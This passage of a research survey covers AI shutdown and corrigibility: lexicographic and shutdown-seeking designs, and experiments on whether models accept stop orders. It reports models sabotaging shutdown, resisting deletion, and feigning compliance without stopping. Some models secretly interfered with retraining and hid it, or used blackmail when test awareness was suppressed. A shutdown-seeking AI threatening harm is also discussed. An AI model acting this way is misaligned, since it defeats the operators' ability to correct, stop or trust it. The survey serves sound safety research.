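Another approach lets the agent care about shutdown but makes it care most about following the instruction it has received. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli and colleagues assume that the value of a task and the shutdown instruction do not depend on each other. They prove that an agent can then avoid both blocking and causing shutdown only if the value it places on shutting down depends on what the person has asked for, so that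 it values stopping when told to stop and running when told to run.

The simplest approach is to give the agent a bonus for complying with a shutdown, but no fixed bonus is always large enough. If complying earns 100 and each unfinished task is worth 10, the agent obeys when three tasks remain but disobeys when eleven remain, because finishing them is worth 110. An infinite bonus doesn't work either. Infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 9, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

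Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic order, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction and considers the task only if they tie. No number of completed tasks can outweigh compliance, but the agent can still distinguish better work from worse. They prove that this order meets their requirements for shutdown.

They also explain why an agent might not learn such an ordering from examples of what people prefer. If the examples do not record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever preference is more common and apply it everywhere. They suggest building in the top level by hand and having the agent learn only the task. They leave how to do that to future work, and they have not tried it on a language model.

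The proof also takes the person's instruction as given, so it does not cover an agent that talks the person out of giving one, or that spends years preparing to control the button. Strict priority is also awkward when nothing is certain. If one plan leaves the agent 99.9999% likely to comply and another leaves it 99.99991% likely, the agent must choose the second, however much worse that plan is for the task. Soares and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem, in which an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use its resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down.

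Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the idea to five goals. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth, so finite weights are enough to preserve this order. Nayebi proves that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays bounded over many steps, even for agents that create other agents, provided the agent has learned each goal with only small errors and plans nearly optimally. These conditions would be hard for a language model to meet, and the paper does not include a trained model. However, the design does give the agent a reason to look after its switch, which utility indifference does not.

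*Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses rules that an agent must never break, but acknowledges that an agent pursuing other aims would still look for loopholes. Developers would have to state each rule precisely and train the agent thoroughly to follow it, so much of the original difficulty would remain.

A rule that puts stop orders first also has to specify whose orders count. *ShutdownMod* hid fake stop requests in files and query results that agents read during their work, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, and Claude Fable 5 stopped for one.

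## Giving an AI the goal of being switched off

An AI whose first goal is to be switched off has no reason to protect itself from a kill switch. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving AIs this goal and a second goal of doing useful work, which they would pursue as long as they could not reach the switch.

Conitzer means this as a failsafe for an AI that turns out stronger than its makers expected, as Claude Mythos Preview did at hacking. It would work like a boiler's safety valve, which opens at a certain pressure. A weak AI would do its work, but one strong enough to be dangerous would find its way to the switch and stop. The failsafe wouldn't depend on staff noticing the danger or being willing to give up a system that was making money.

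### Earlier versions of the idea

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. The paper defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more input and takes no more actions. In the model, death has the same effect as receiving a reward of 0 forever.

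Death is worth 0 to the agent, so whether the agent seeks it depends on the reward it expects from staying on. Suppose an agent would earn 0.5 on each of the next ten steps. Staying on is worth 5, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on is worth −5 and it seeks death. Martin and colleagues proved both results for an agent that knows how its environment works. They tentatively suggested building an agent that would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further, but acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

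Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed using this idea to build useful systems. The AI's only final goal would be to shut down, and its owners would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it in exchange for work. They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, and that developers could train for it by rewarding an AI whenever it pressed its off button. The goal also has a natural end, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, whereas an AI told to make a thousand paperclips may keep recounting them in case it made a mistake.

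Goldstein and Robinson expect the goal of being switched off to be easier to train into an AI than the exact balance that utility indifference requires. However, the AI might resist attempts to remove this goal, so it would not be fully corrigible.

Offering an AI shutdown as a reward for finishing a task can hide its ability to reach the switch by itself. Suppose the task takes two hours, and the AI has a 1% chance per hour of breaking out and reaching the switch. Breaking out would take 100 hours on average, so it does the task. A stronger AI with a 90% chance per hour would need only a little over an hour on average, so it would break out instead. But if the stronger AI could also finish the task in half an hour, it would do the task, and nobody would learn that it could break out.

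If shutdown is not a reward for working, and work is only the AI's second goal after shutdown, the stronger AI breaks out however fast it works. The weaker one may waste its time trying to break out. Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short while. That seems to require giving shutdown a large but limited weight, because under a strict ranking the AI would pursue even a tiny chance of breaking out before doing any work.

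### Two enclosures and a button

Conitzer's design has four parts:

1. **A weak inner enclosure.** The AI starts inside it. Any ability that would worry the operators should be enough to break out.
2. **An off button just outside.** It should be extremely simple, fast and reliable.
3. **A strong outer enclosure.** Breaking out of this one should be as slow and difficult as possible.
4. **A narrow channel to the world**, such as text messages, through which the AI does its work.

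The operators explain all this to the AI and tell it that breaking out of the outer enclosure is the wrong way to shut down. They must not make the inner enclosure too strong, because the AI might then be able to do harm through the text channel but unable to reach the button that shuts it down.

Each dangerous ability therefore needs its own route to shutdown. The table includes suggestions from *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post with a similar proposal.

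| Dangerous ability | Way to the off button | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the web | A web page that triggers shutdown when visited | Conitzer |
| Manipulating people | Puzzles about what other people think, easier than real manipulation | Conitzer |
| Hacking | A safe that opens to an AI able to break its codes | Goldstein and Robinson |
| Disobeying orders | An order not to shut down, which the AI has to disobey | Goldstein and Robinson |
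| Understanding its own situation | A puzzle that only an AI with this understanding would notice | *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* |

### The web page

Suppose a drug company has an AI that answers chemists' questions by text and has no internet access. The operators create a public web page, connect it to the AI's off switch and give the AI the address. As long as the AI can't reach the page, it answers questions. Then it finds a flaw in the text program that lets it send requests to the internet. It could use the flaw to rent computers or copy itself, but a single request to the page achieves its first goal immediately, so it sends the request and is switched off.

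The staff can then learn from how it stopped. *Self-shutdown AI*, a forum post with a similar setup, describes a hypothetical AI that can get itself shut down by designing proteins. Its owners either get the solution they wanted or, if the AI stops by sending a web request, learn that the enclosure has a hole.

A search engine or a prankster could also visit the page, but a long random address would prevent most false alarms. The AI might also persuade a chemist to visit it. That would be a useful warning if the AI had to really manipulate the chemist, but a curious chemist might click on the link anyway.

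Such a page might have helped OpenAI, whose agents got online weeks before the company stopped them. If the agents' goal had been to be shut down, and one visit to the page had stopped the whole run, the first agent to get online could have ended it. But their goal was a passing score, and a sentence in their instructions might not have changed that.

### Stopping in the wrong way

An AI whose goal is to be off might choose a destructive way to achieve it. Conitzer's extreme example is blowing up the world. If the goal were instead to press the button, the AI might find a way to press it without shutting down. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

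The AI might also try to make sure that nobody ever restarts it. Goldstein and Robinson think the goal of permanent shutdown is safer than the goal of temporary shutdown, because an AI that expects to wake up may first set up defences to protect itself while it is off. But commenters on *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the forum version of their paper, point out that the surest way for an AI to stay off is to kill everyone who could restart it. Neither goal removes the danger, so the goal would also have to limit what the AI does to the rest of the world.

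It is also unclear what the AI would have to switch off. In the same discussion, the writer Gwern asks whether "itself" would include other running copies, modified versions or new models that it had trained. A narrow definition would let the AI leave dangerous successors behind, but Goldstein and Robinson recognise that a broad one might lead it to destroy a great deal to be sure that every copy was gone.

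Another risk is that the AI delays shutdown to improve its chances of success. Suppose visiting the page has a 99% chance of working, and a day of preparation would raise this to 99.9%. An AI that cares only about whether it shuts down will spend the day preparing, perhaps by taking over other computers. If shutdown loses 1% of its value with each hour of delay, preparing is worth 0.999 × 0.99²⁴, or about 0.78, compared with 0.99 for acting at once. Goldstein and Robinson add that preparation could backfire if people noticed and blocked it. But the more an AI values speed, the more willing it will be to use a fast method that does damage.

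### Threats and real harm

Soares and colleagues rejected AIs that seek shutdown because such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button. Some of the forum's commenters fear that it would hurt people until somebody switched it off. An ordinary AI that threatens to blow up a building risks being shut down, but an AI that seeks shutdown could make the same threat to achieve its goal.

One commenter suggests switching the AI off as soon as it makes any plausible threat, since people would lose only the AI's work. That might prevent harm, but threats would then be the AI's easiest way to get switched off, and it might never do any work.

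Goldstein and Robinson propose a slow shutdown instead. When the AI misbehaves, its operators cut its computing power until it can do almost nothing, even to hurry its shutdown. Misbehaving is then a slower way to get shut down than doing the work. This is a better answer, but it requires operators who still control the computers, and it comes too late if the AI has already done serious harm.

In the forum version, Goldstein and Robinson also suggest two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the AI seeks and a "sad" one that it avoids. Operators could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. But this brings back the original shutdown problem, because the AI would have a reason to disable the button that triggers the sad shutdown.

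### A dangerous ability with no way out

The design protects people only from abilities that open the inner enclosure. If the operators forget an ability, or make its puzzle too hard, the AI can use that ability while still unable to reach the button. Conitzer hopes that one exit may cover several abilities, since an AI that can manipulate people could probably get someone to visit a web page. He accepts that designers may misjudge this.

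*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* raises the possibility that some abilities have no suitable puzzle, because every puzzle is either so easy that any useful AI can solve it or so hard that only an uncontrollable one can. The puzzles also give the AI a reason to develop the abilities that people fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that other AIs would want these abilities too, since they help with most goals, and that this AI would use them only to shut itself down. The second point holds only if the AI has the intended goal.

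An AI might also work out how to reach the button only after people had depended on it for years. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never. Falling back on an older model might not help, because if a newly published discovery had revealed the solution, the older model could use it too.

### The goal the AI actually learns

Telling an AI that its first goal is to shut down doesn't guarantee that it will put shutdown first. Conitzer gives the example of a model trained to complete every objective, which might delay shutting down until it had done its second task as well as possible.

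A model may also agree to a shutdown and then not carry it out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand over to a replacement. The models acted to preserve themselves in 26% of episodes. In 43% of those episodes, the model appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed. These models did not have shutdown as their first goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often the safety valve would fail. Still, operators should test whether the AI presses the button instead of relying on what it says it would do.

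Rewarding an AI for pressing the button can also go wrong. Goldstein and Robinson warn that the AI may come to value the button itself, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Gwern expects a general model to learn to press the button only in the training environments that reward doing so.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes another possible error. If an AI is also rewarded for steps towards shutdown, it can score higher by staying on and repeating those steps. Suppose it gets 1 point for each approach to the button and 10 for shutting down. An AI that approaches and retreats twelve times gets 12 points, while one that goes straight to the button and presses it gets 11. In earlier research that the paper cites, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely instead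 of finishing the level, because it had been trained with a reward that favoured getting closer.

### Restarting with a harder exit

When an AI with this goal shuts itself down, its owners lose a useful system and may want it back. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at an ability of 100 on some scale, and needs an ability of 70 to reach its off switch. The AI shuts itself down, and its owners raise the requirement to 80 and restart it. After two more shutdowns, the requirement is 105. An AI with an ability of 102 is now dangerous and can't reach the switch.

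Conitzer worries that companies would compete in this way, each accepting a little more risk. Goldstein and Robinson see restarts more favourably, because a safe failure lets designers correct the environment and try again. Whether a restart is safe depends on what the staff have learned. If they find that the AI got out through a harmless software fault, they can fix it and leave the other exits alone. But if they don't know how it got out, making it harder to get out only removes the warning. OpenAI's early restart of its tests in July suggests that staff under pressure may restart before they know the cause.

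Commenters on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* worry that an AI capable of suffering might suffer from wanting not to exist, in which case restarting it repeatedly could be cruel.

### What could be proved

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI. It describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list, there has to be another list, with every score lower, for which four assumptions hold:

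1. Any AI with at least the lower scores can break out of the inner enclosure.
2. Developers finish evaluating an AI with scores between the two lists before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
4. The developers then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

Before developers created a dangerous AI with the goal of being switched off, they would try a weaker one, which would shut itself down. They would then stop, so they would never create the dangerous one.

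The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. Suppose an AI is dangerous if it scores 8 or more for either hacking or persuasion. An AI that scores 9 for hacking and 2 for persuasion could not use an exit that requires 5 for both, so one exit must require only hacking, say a score of 6. Even then, the second assumption fails if one model scores 5 for hacking and the next scores 9. The stronger model might press the button, but it would already be dangerous.

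The argument depends heavily on the fourth assumption, that developers will give up building stronger AIs at the first warning. Developers violate this assumption if they restart the AI after making it harder for the AI to get itself switched off.

Conitzer also considers the weaker claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. He doubts that anyone could prove this in general, because an AI that escaped by mistake might happen to do good. The possibility of threats seems a stronger reason for doubt, because the shutdown goal gives an AI more reason to hurt people in order to get switched off.

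### Compared with an ordinary tripwire

An ordinary tripwire gives an AI that wants to keep running a reason to hide its dangerous abilities and actions. An AI that seeks shutdown would reveal a dangerous ability by using it to reach the button. This is the proposal's main attraction, because current monitoring misses so much.

The advantage disappears if the AI secretly has some other goal. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a dangerous AI could imitate a safe one until its release. It would leave the exits alone, just as an AI too weak to open them would. Operators could add an exit that the model can certainly open and check whether the model uses it. But an AI that expected to be restarted might accept one shutdown to keep up the pretence.

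Nobody appears to have tested the proposal on a capable model. Conitzer reports no experiment, and neither do Goldstein and Robinson. *ShutdownMod* cites the earlier work but tests only obedience to a stop order. An AI that sought shutdown would easily pass that test, even if it would also hurt people to get the order.

The closest evidence comes from small agents in simple games. *DERAIL* (2020) explains that many imitation learning programs wrongly give the end of a game a value of zero, which can push an agent to carry on as long as possible if its other rewards are positive, or to finish early if they are negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both effects. Agents with only positive rewards always played until time ran out and never learned the task. In one game, agents with only negative rewards finished sooner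 than agents with balanced rewards but succeeded less often, because they sometimes ended the game without doing the task. These results support Martin and colleagues' point about the sign of rewards, but the agents had no way to threaten anyone or copy themselves.

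## Testing whether present models accept shutdown

Leading developers ask their models to accept being switched off, not to want it. Researchers test for acceptance by giving a model a task, ordering it to stop partway through and recording what it does next. Most models now stop nearly every time if the order is clear and the sender can prove who they are, but some often fail to stop if either condition is missing.

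### What developers ask for

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that requires its models to accept shutdown. OpenAI gave more detail on 29 October, when it revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

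The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from August, already barred models from aiming to escape shutdown. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the two versions and finds that the new one has a separate principle on oversight. OpenAI placed this principle at the highest level, so nothing a customer writes in a conversation can override it. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must obey an order to pause or abandon a task. It must not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring. The same duties apply to people's control over future models. A model that disagrees can raise its concerns through proper channels, where they exist.

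Under the same principle, the model must treat its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident, and may not put it above a legitimate decision by the people in charge. This addresses the weakness of the off-switch game, in which a robot stops deferring once it is sure enough of itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also notes a new rule against getting round a restriction by delegating. Without such a rule, an agent could stop work itself but leave a sub-agent to finish the job.

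Anthropic's counterpart is a document called Claude's Constitution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes passages that tell Claude not to deceive the people it works for, not to secretly sabotage their tasks, and to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Claude may act as a conscientious objector rather than obey blindly, which means it can state its disagreement openly but must not subvert oversight.

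Both companies therefore allow a model to protest but not to interfere. The distinction is workable for most orders, since a model can decline a task without doing harm. It is less clear for a stop order, because the model keeps running while it protests.

Written rules affect a model's behaviour only as far as training teaches the model to follow them. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but admits in that document that its released models do not yet fully reflect it.

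### A maths quiz with an early end

The best-known experiment on this question came from Palisade, the research group that later tested whether models could copy themselves. Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown, and that other models sabotaged it less often.

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models investigated why, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team gave a similar quiz, mainly to the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time until none were left, then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it would be unable to submit any answers.

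The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. If it submitted early, saved its work or looked around first, the run counted as a failure. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage, so the model did not necessarily resist shutdown in every failed run. The table gives the results for 1,000 runs in each condition.

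| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and someone would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

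Gemini's reasoning suggests why some runs failed. In every failure after an advance warning, it included a statement that the model had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least keep its progress. Gemini also sometimes did nothing, apparently because it took inaction to be the way to accept a shutdown. The researchers therefore added an instruction to keep requesting problems in the priority condition, which probably accounts for a little of the rise from 84% to 100%.

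They then gave the same priority instructions to o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, with or without the threat of replacement. Both also complied in all 500 runs when the shutdown came after the task.

In a third of the runs in which Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, it raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown was the real puzzle. Among the smaller number of runs in which it failed to comply after a warning, the share was 89%. Another copy of Gemini classified the runs, and people checked a sample. The study gives no such figures for the runs in which Gemini complied, so it doesn't show whether considering this possibility made disobedience more likely.

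### Unclear orders, or a reason to keep running

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to two conflicting instructions with no clear order of priority. Clarifying the priority ended the resistance. If the model had valued its own survival, telling it that it was about to be wiped should have brought the resistance back, but it didn't. The researchers see the original result more as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than as evidence of a model with its own agenda. They don't claim that their wording would work in other settings, and they don't rule out that the model has a mild preference for staying on.

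In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own quiz and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. DeepMind concluded that models are very sensitive, perhaps too sensitive, to how people instruct them.

In the discussion below the study, a critic argued that "ambiguity" does not explain Gemini's behaviour. In the critic's view, Gemini inferred that shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and a sufficiently explicit instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. The critic added that developers can write an instruction for each bad behaviour they think of, but a smart enough model will find others that nobody listed, and training on longer tasks should strengthen this kind of reasoning. On this account, the model does not need a lasting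 goal of survival, because each new instance can infer that it has to keep running.

One of the researchers agreed that Gemini had reasoned in this way about the maths task, but thought it important that the goal came from the instructions. If people can set a model's goal for each session, they can also set a rule that overrides it, such as never resisting shutdown. The researcher would worry much more about a model that kept its own goal across sessions, since an instruction might not override that goal. The critic replied that the danger would be about the same if every instance, whatever its goal, reached the same conclusion about staying on.

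Another reader doubted that the warned version was ambiguous at all. If you were told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who came for your pen take it, the reader suggested, you would not hide the pen. The researchers instead compared the quiz to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the game.

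The pen seems to be the fairer comparison for the instruction, and the escape room for how Gemini understood its situation. But the escape room comparison would not much reassure someone with a kill switch, because a model that mistakes a real stop order for a puzzle still keeps running.

The experiment cannot settle the wider dispute, since both explanations predict most of the results in the table. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is over, so full compliance at that point also fits the critic's account. The results of threatening to wipe the model are more informative, and they count against a strong wish to survive. However, the researchers made that threat only alongside instructions that already produced 100% compliance, so a mild wish would not have shown. If they had added the threat to the ordinary warning, under which Gemini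 complied 84% of the time, even a small effect might have lowered compliance.

A more direct test would be to give a model its goal through training and then order it to stop. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case.

### Stop orders in the middle of ordinary work

The quiz had one kind of task and one kind of notice. *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers far more situations by reusing records of work that agents have already done. The researchers cut off a record partway through, insert a shutdown request and ask a model what it will do next.

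The study used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to repair), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). Each test gave one of seven models one of six requests at one of ten points in a task, for a total of 63,000 tests. One request was a polite order to stop. The other five announced an emergency halt, a breakdown elsewhere in the company, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget.

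Each request in the main tests carried a digital signature. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check that the signature belonged to its trusted operator. The researchers also ran the six requests without signatures. The table shows how often each model failed to stop for genuine requests and, in the last column, how often it obeyed the fake ones hidden in files and query results.

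| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Fake orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
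| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 looks quite disobedient when orders are unsigned and almost perfectly obedient when they are signed. It also ignored nearly all the fake orders, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, will stop for almost anyone. A test can't distinguish a disobedient model from a careful one if the model has no way to identify the sender. The comparison between signed and unsigned tests is slightly rough, because the unsigned tests used one point per task and request instead of ten. DeepSeek's rate on Terminal-Bench was actually a little lower without signatures.

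Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. The check had already confirmed that the request was genuine in 61% of failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

The reasons models gave often concerned the task. They said it took priority in 12% of failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat, and in other failures they said they had nearly finished. Kimi treated the warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those cases came from Qwen, and the signature check that would have resolved the doubt was rarely used. More than half the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason, and a stated reason may differ from the real cause.

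Cancelling the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections. This fits the idea that models keep going to finish their work, because cancellation removes the reason to finish. It also suggests that operators could make an agent more likely to stop by telling it that nobody needs the result any more, provided that this is true.

The effect of timing differed between models. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated the request as less suspicious. Tests run only at the start of a task would have underestimated DeepSeek's later failure rate and overestimated Qwen's.

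Some of the failures are mild. In 18.5% of failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for more time, but selected "postpone" instead of "stop". Listing postponement and refusal among the available actions may have encouraged this slightly. On the two other collections, most of the models that failed carried on with the task without openly refusing. Without signatures, 77% of failures took this form. Monitoring only for refusals would miss them, so an operator should check that the work has ceased rather than rely on the agent's reply.

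The tests also ended with the model's reply, and the researchers blocked any commands it proposed, so a promise to stop does not prove that an agent would have stayed stopped. An agent that persuaded its operator never to order a shutdown would get a perfect score. All the tasks were in software, and because every goal came from the instructions, the results do not show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training.

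### Staged conflicts with an operator

Lynch and colleagues searched more deliberately for misbehavior. They wrote scenarios in which a model had a motive to act against its operator, and used an auditing program to simulate the people and computer systems around the model. When they found a striking case, they usually repeated the scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models.

Only one of the cases they published in the summer of 2026 is about shutdown. An agent running on Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began shutting it down, the agent took steps to preserve itself and hid some of them after the operator objected. Its reasoning mentioned the risk of deletion but not an unfinished task. This is some evidence against the view that a plain instruction is enough, although the instruction did not say that shutdown took priority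 over everything else. The case is also a single transcript from a search designed to find failures, with no figure for how often this happened.

A model that accepted its own shutdown might still protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) addresses this possibility, and one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios comes close to it. In that scenario, a company is about to retrain a model in a way that may leave it unable to say that it withdraws its consent. The agent running the training has objected, and the project's leader has overruled it.

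Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did so secretly. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the training without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Both kinds would violate OpenAI's new principle, which covers human control of future models. Secret interference is far worse for a kill switch, because an operator who knows about an obstruction can remove it.

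Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another scenario might have elicited the same behavior from a different model.

The same researchers found a problem with using AI to grade such tests. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74% of the time when it read that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3% of the time when it read that a "yes" would do so. Models from other companies showed this bias much less, though the researchers had chosen transcripts that appealed to Claude's values in particular.

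A grader that sympathised with a model resisting shutdown might be unreliable in the same way. *ShutdownMod* largely avoids this risk because it uses fixed rules to decide whether a model stopped, and uses an AI only to sort the reasons. Google DeepMind also used a simple main measure, which was whether the model's next action was the right request.

### What a clean result can show

Gemini's 1,000 compliant runs out of 1,000 do not mean that it would never fail. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that such a result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

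(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.3%, about one in twenty series of 1,000 runs would still contain no failures. At 0.1%, more than one in three would.

A large company may stop agents very often, and at a rate of 0.3%, a million stops would produce 3,000 failures. A tester would need about three million runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. The upper limit on the rate is 0.6% for o3 and o4-mini, which had 500 runs in each condition, and 14% for a model that never interfered secretly in Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs.

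These limits assume that each run is independent, which is often untrue. Four models had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each, which gives a limit of 0.1% under the formula. But those 3,000 tests came from only 50 sessions. If a model behaved the same way throughout each session, there would be 50 independent results and the limit would be almost 6%. The correct limit is somewhere between the two. Adding new tasks would narrow the range faster than running more tests on the same ones.

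*ShutdownMod* allows for this by resampling whole tasks when it calculates its margins of error, but the method doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample also has none. Grok 4.6 stopped in all 300 of its unsigned SWE-bench tests, so its published interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. The formula above gives an upper limit of 1% for the failure rate, even if all 300 results were independent.

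A bigger difficulty is that the model may know it is in a test. Suppose it recognises some tests and always behaves well in those, but never thinks it is being tested in real use. Then only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about real use. The table shows how often the model could still resist shutdown in real use after 1,000 test runs without resistance.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest plausible failure rate in real use | Failures in a million real stops |
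|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 30% | 300,000 |

If the model recognised every test, the clean result would not rule out any behaviour elsewhere, and more runs would not help.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test matters this much. In an earlier Anthropic scenario, a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so until researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents its awareness of being tested, after which it used blackmail in about 7% of runs. Suppressing that activity may have changed the model in other ways too, but the original 0% rate clearly did not rule out blackmail under other conditions.

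Recognizing a test can also make a model more likely to resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted because it thought the test was to get around the shutdown, so it might be more obedient in real use than in the experiment. When Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run, it had voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to mean much.

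Tests built from real work should be harder to recognise. *ShutdownMod* had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Transcripts from the two benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or higher once they included the shutdown request. Those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to genuine records of ordinary use. However, the request itself made the SWE-chat transcripts look much more like tests, raising their average from 0.43 to 0.79. The model under test may also notice things that the judges miss.

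Developers have also tried to address this in their written rules. OpenAI's new Model Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. According to 日本時事新聞, the aim is consistent behaviour, so that tests measure safety properly. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter just as much. Anthropic's demand that Claude behave the same whether or not anyone is watching has the same purpose. Recognising a test would make no difference to a model that followed these rules perfectly, but testers cannot assume that models do, because they are partly trying to find out whether a model follows its rules when unobserved.

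Operators can avoid some of this problem by recording real stops. A company that halts a million agents in ordinary business could record whether each one stopped when told to or only when someone ended its process, and nothing about those orders would suggest a test. But routine stops mostly interrupt work that hardly matters. In an emergency, the agent may have much more left to finish and may already have bypassed some of the controls that made routine stops easy.

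## Deciding when to stop a system and who may order it

Even a switch that works every time needs a person or a rule to decide when to use it. Dangerous behaviour is rare, so most alarms are false. The people who could stop a system often lose money by doing so, and a government that can order a stop may order one for bad reasons.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times and one run in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

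| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

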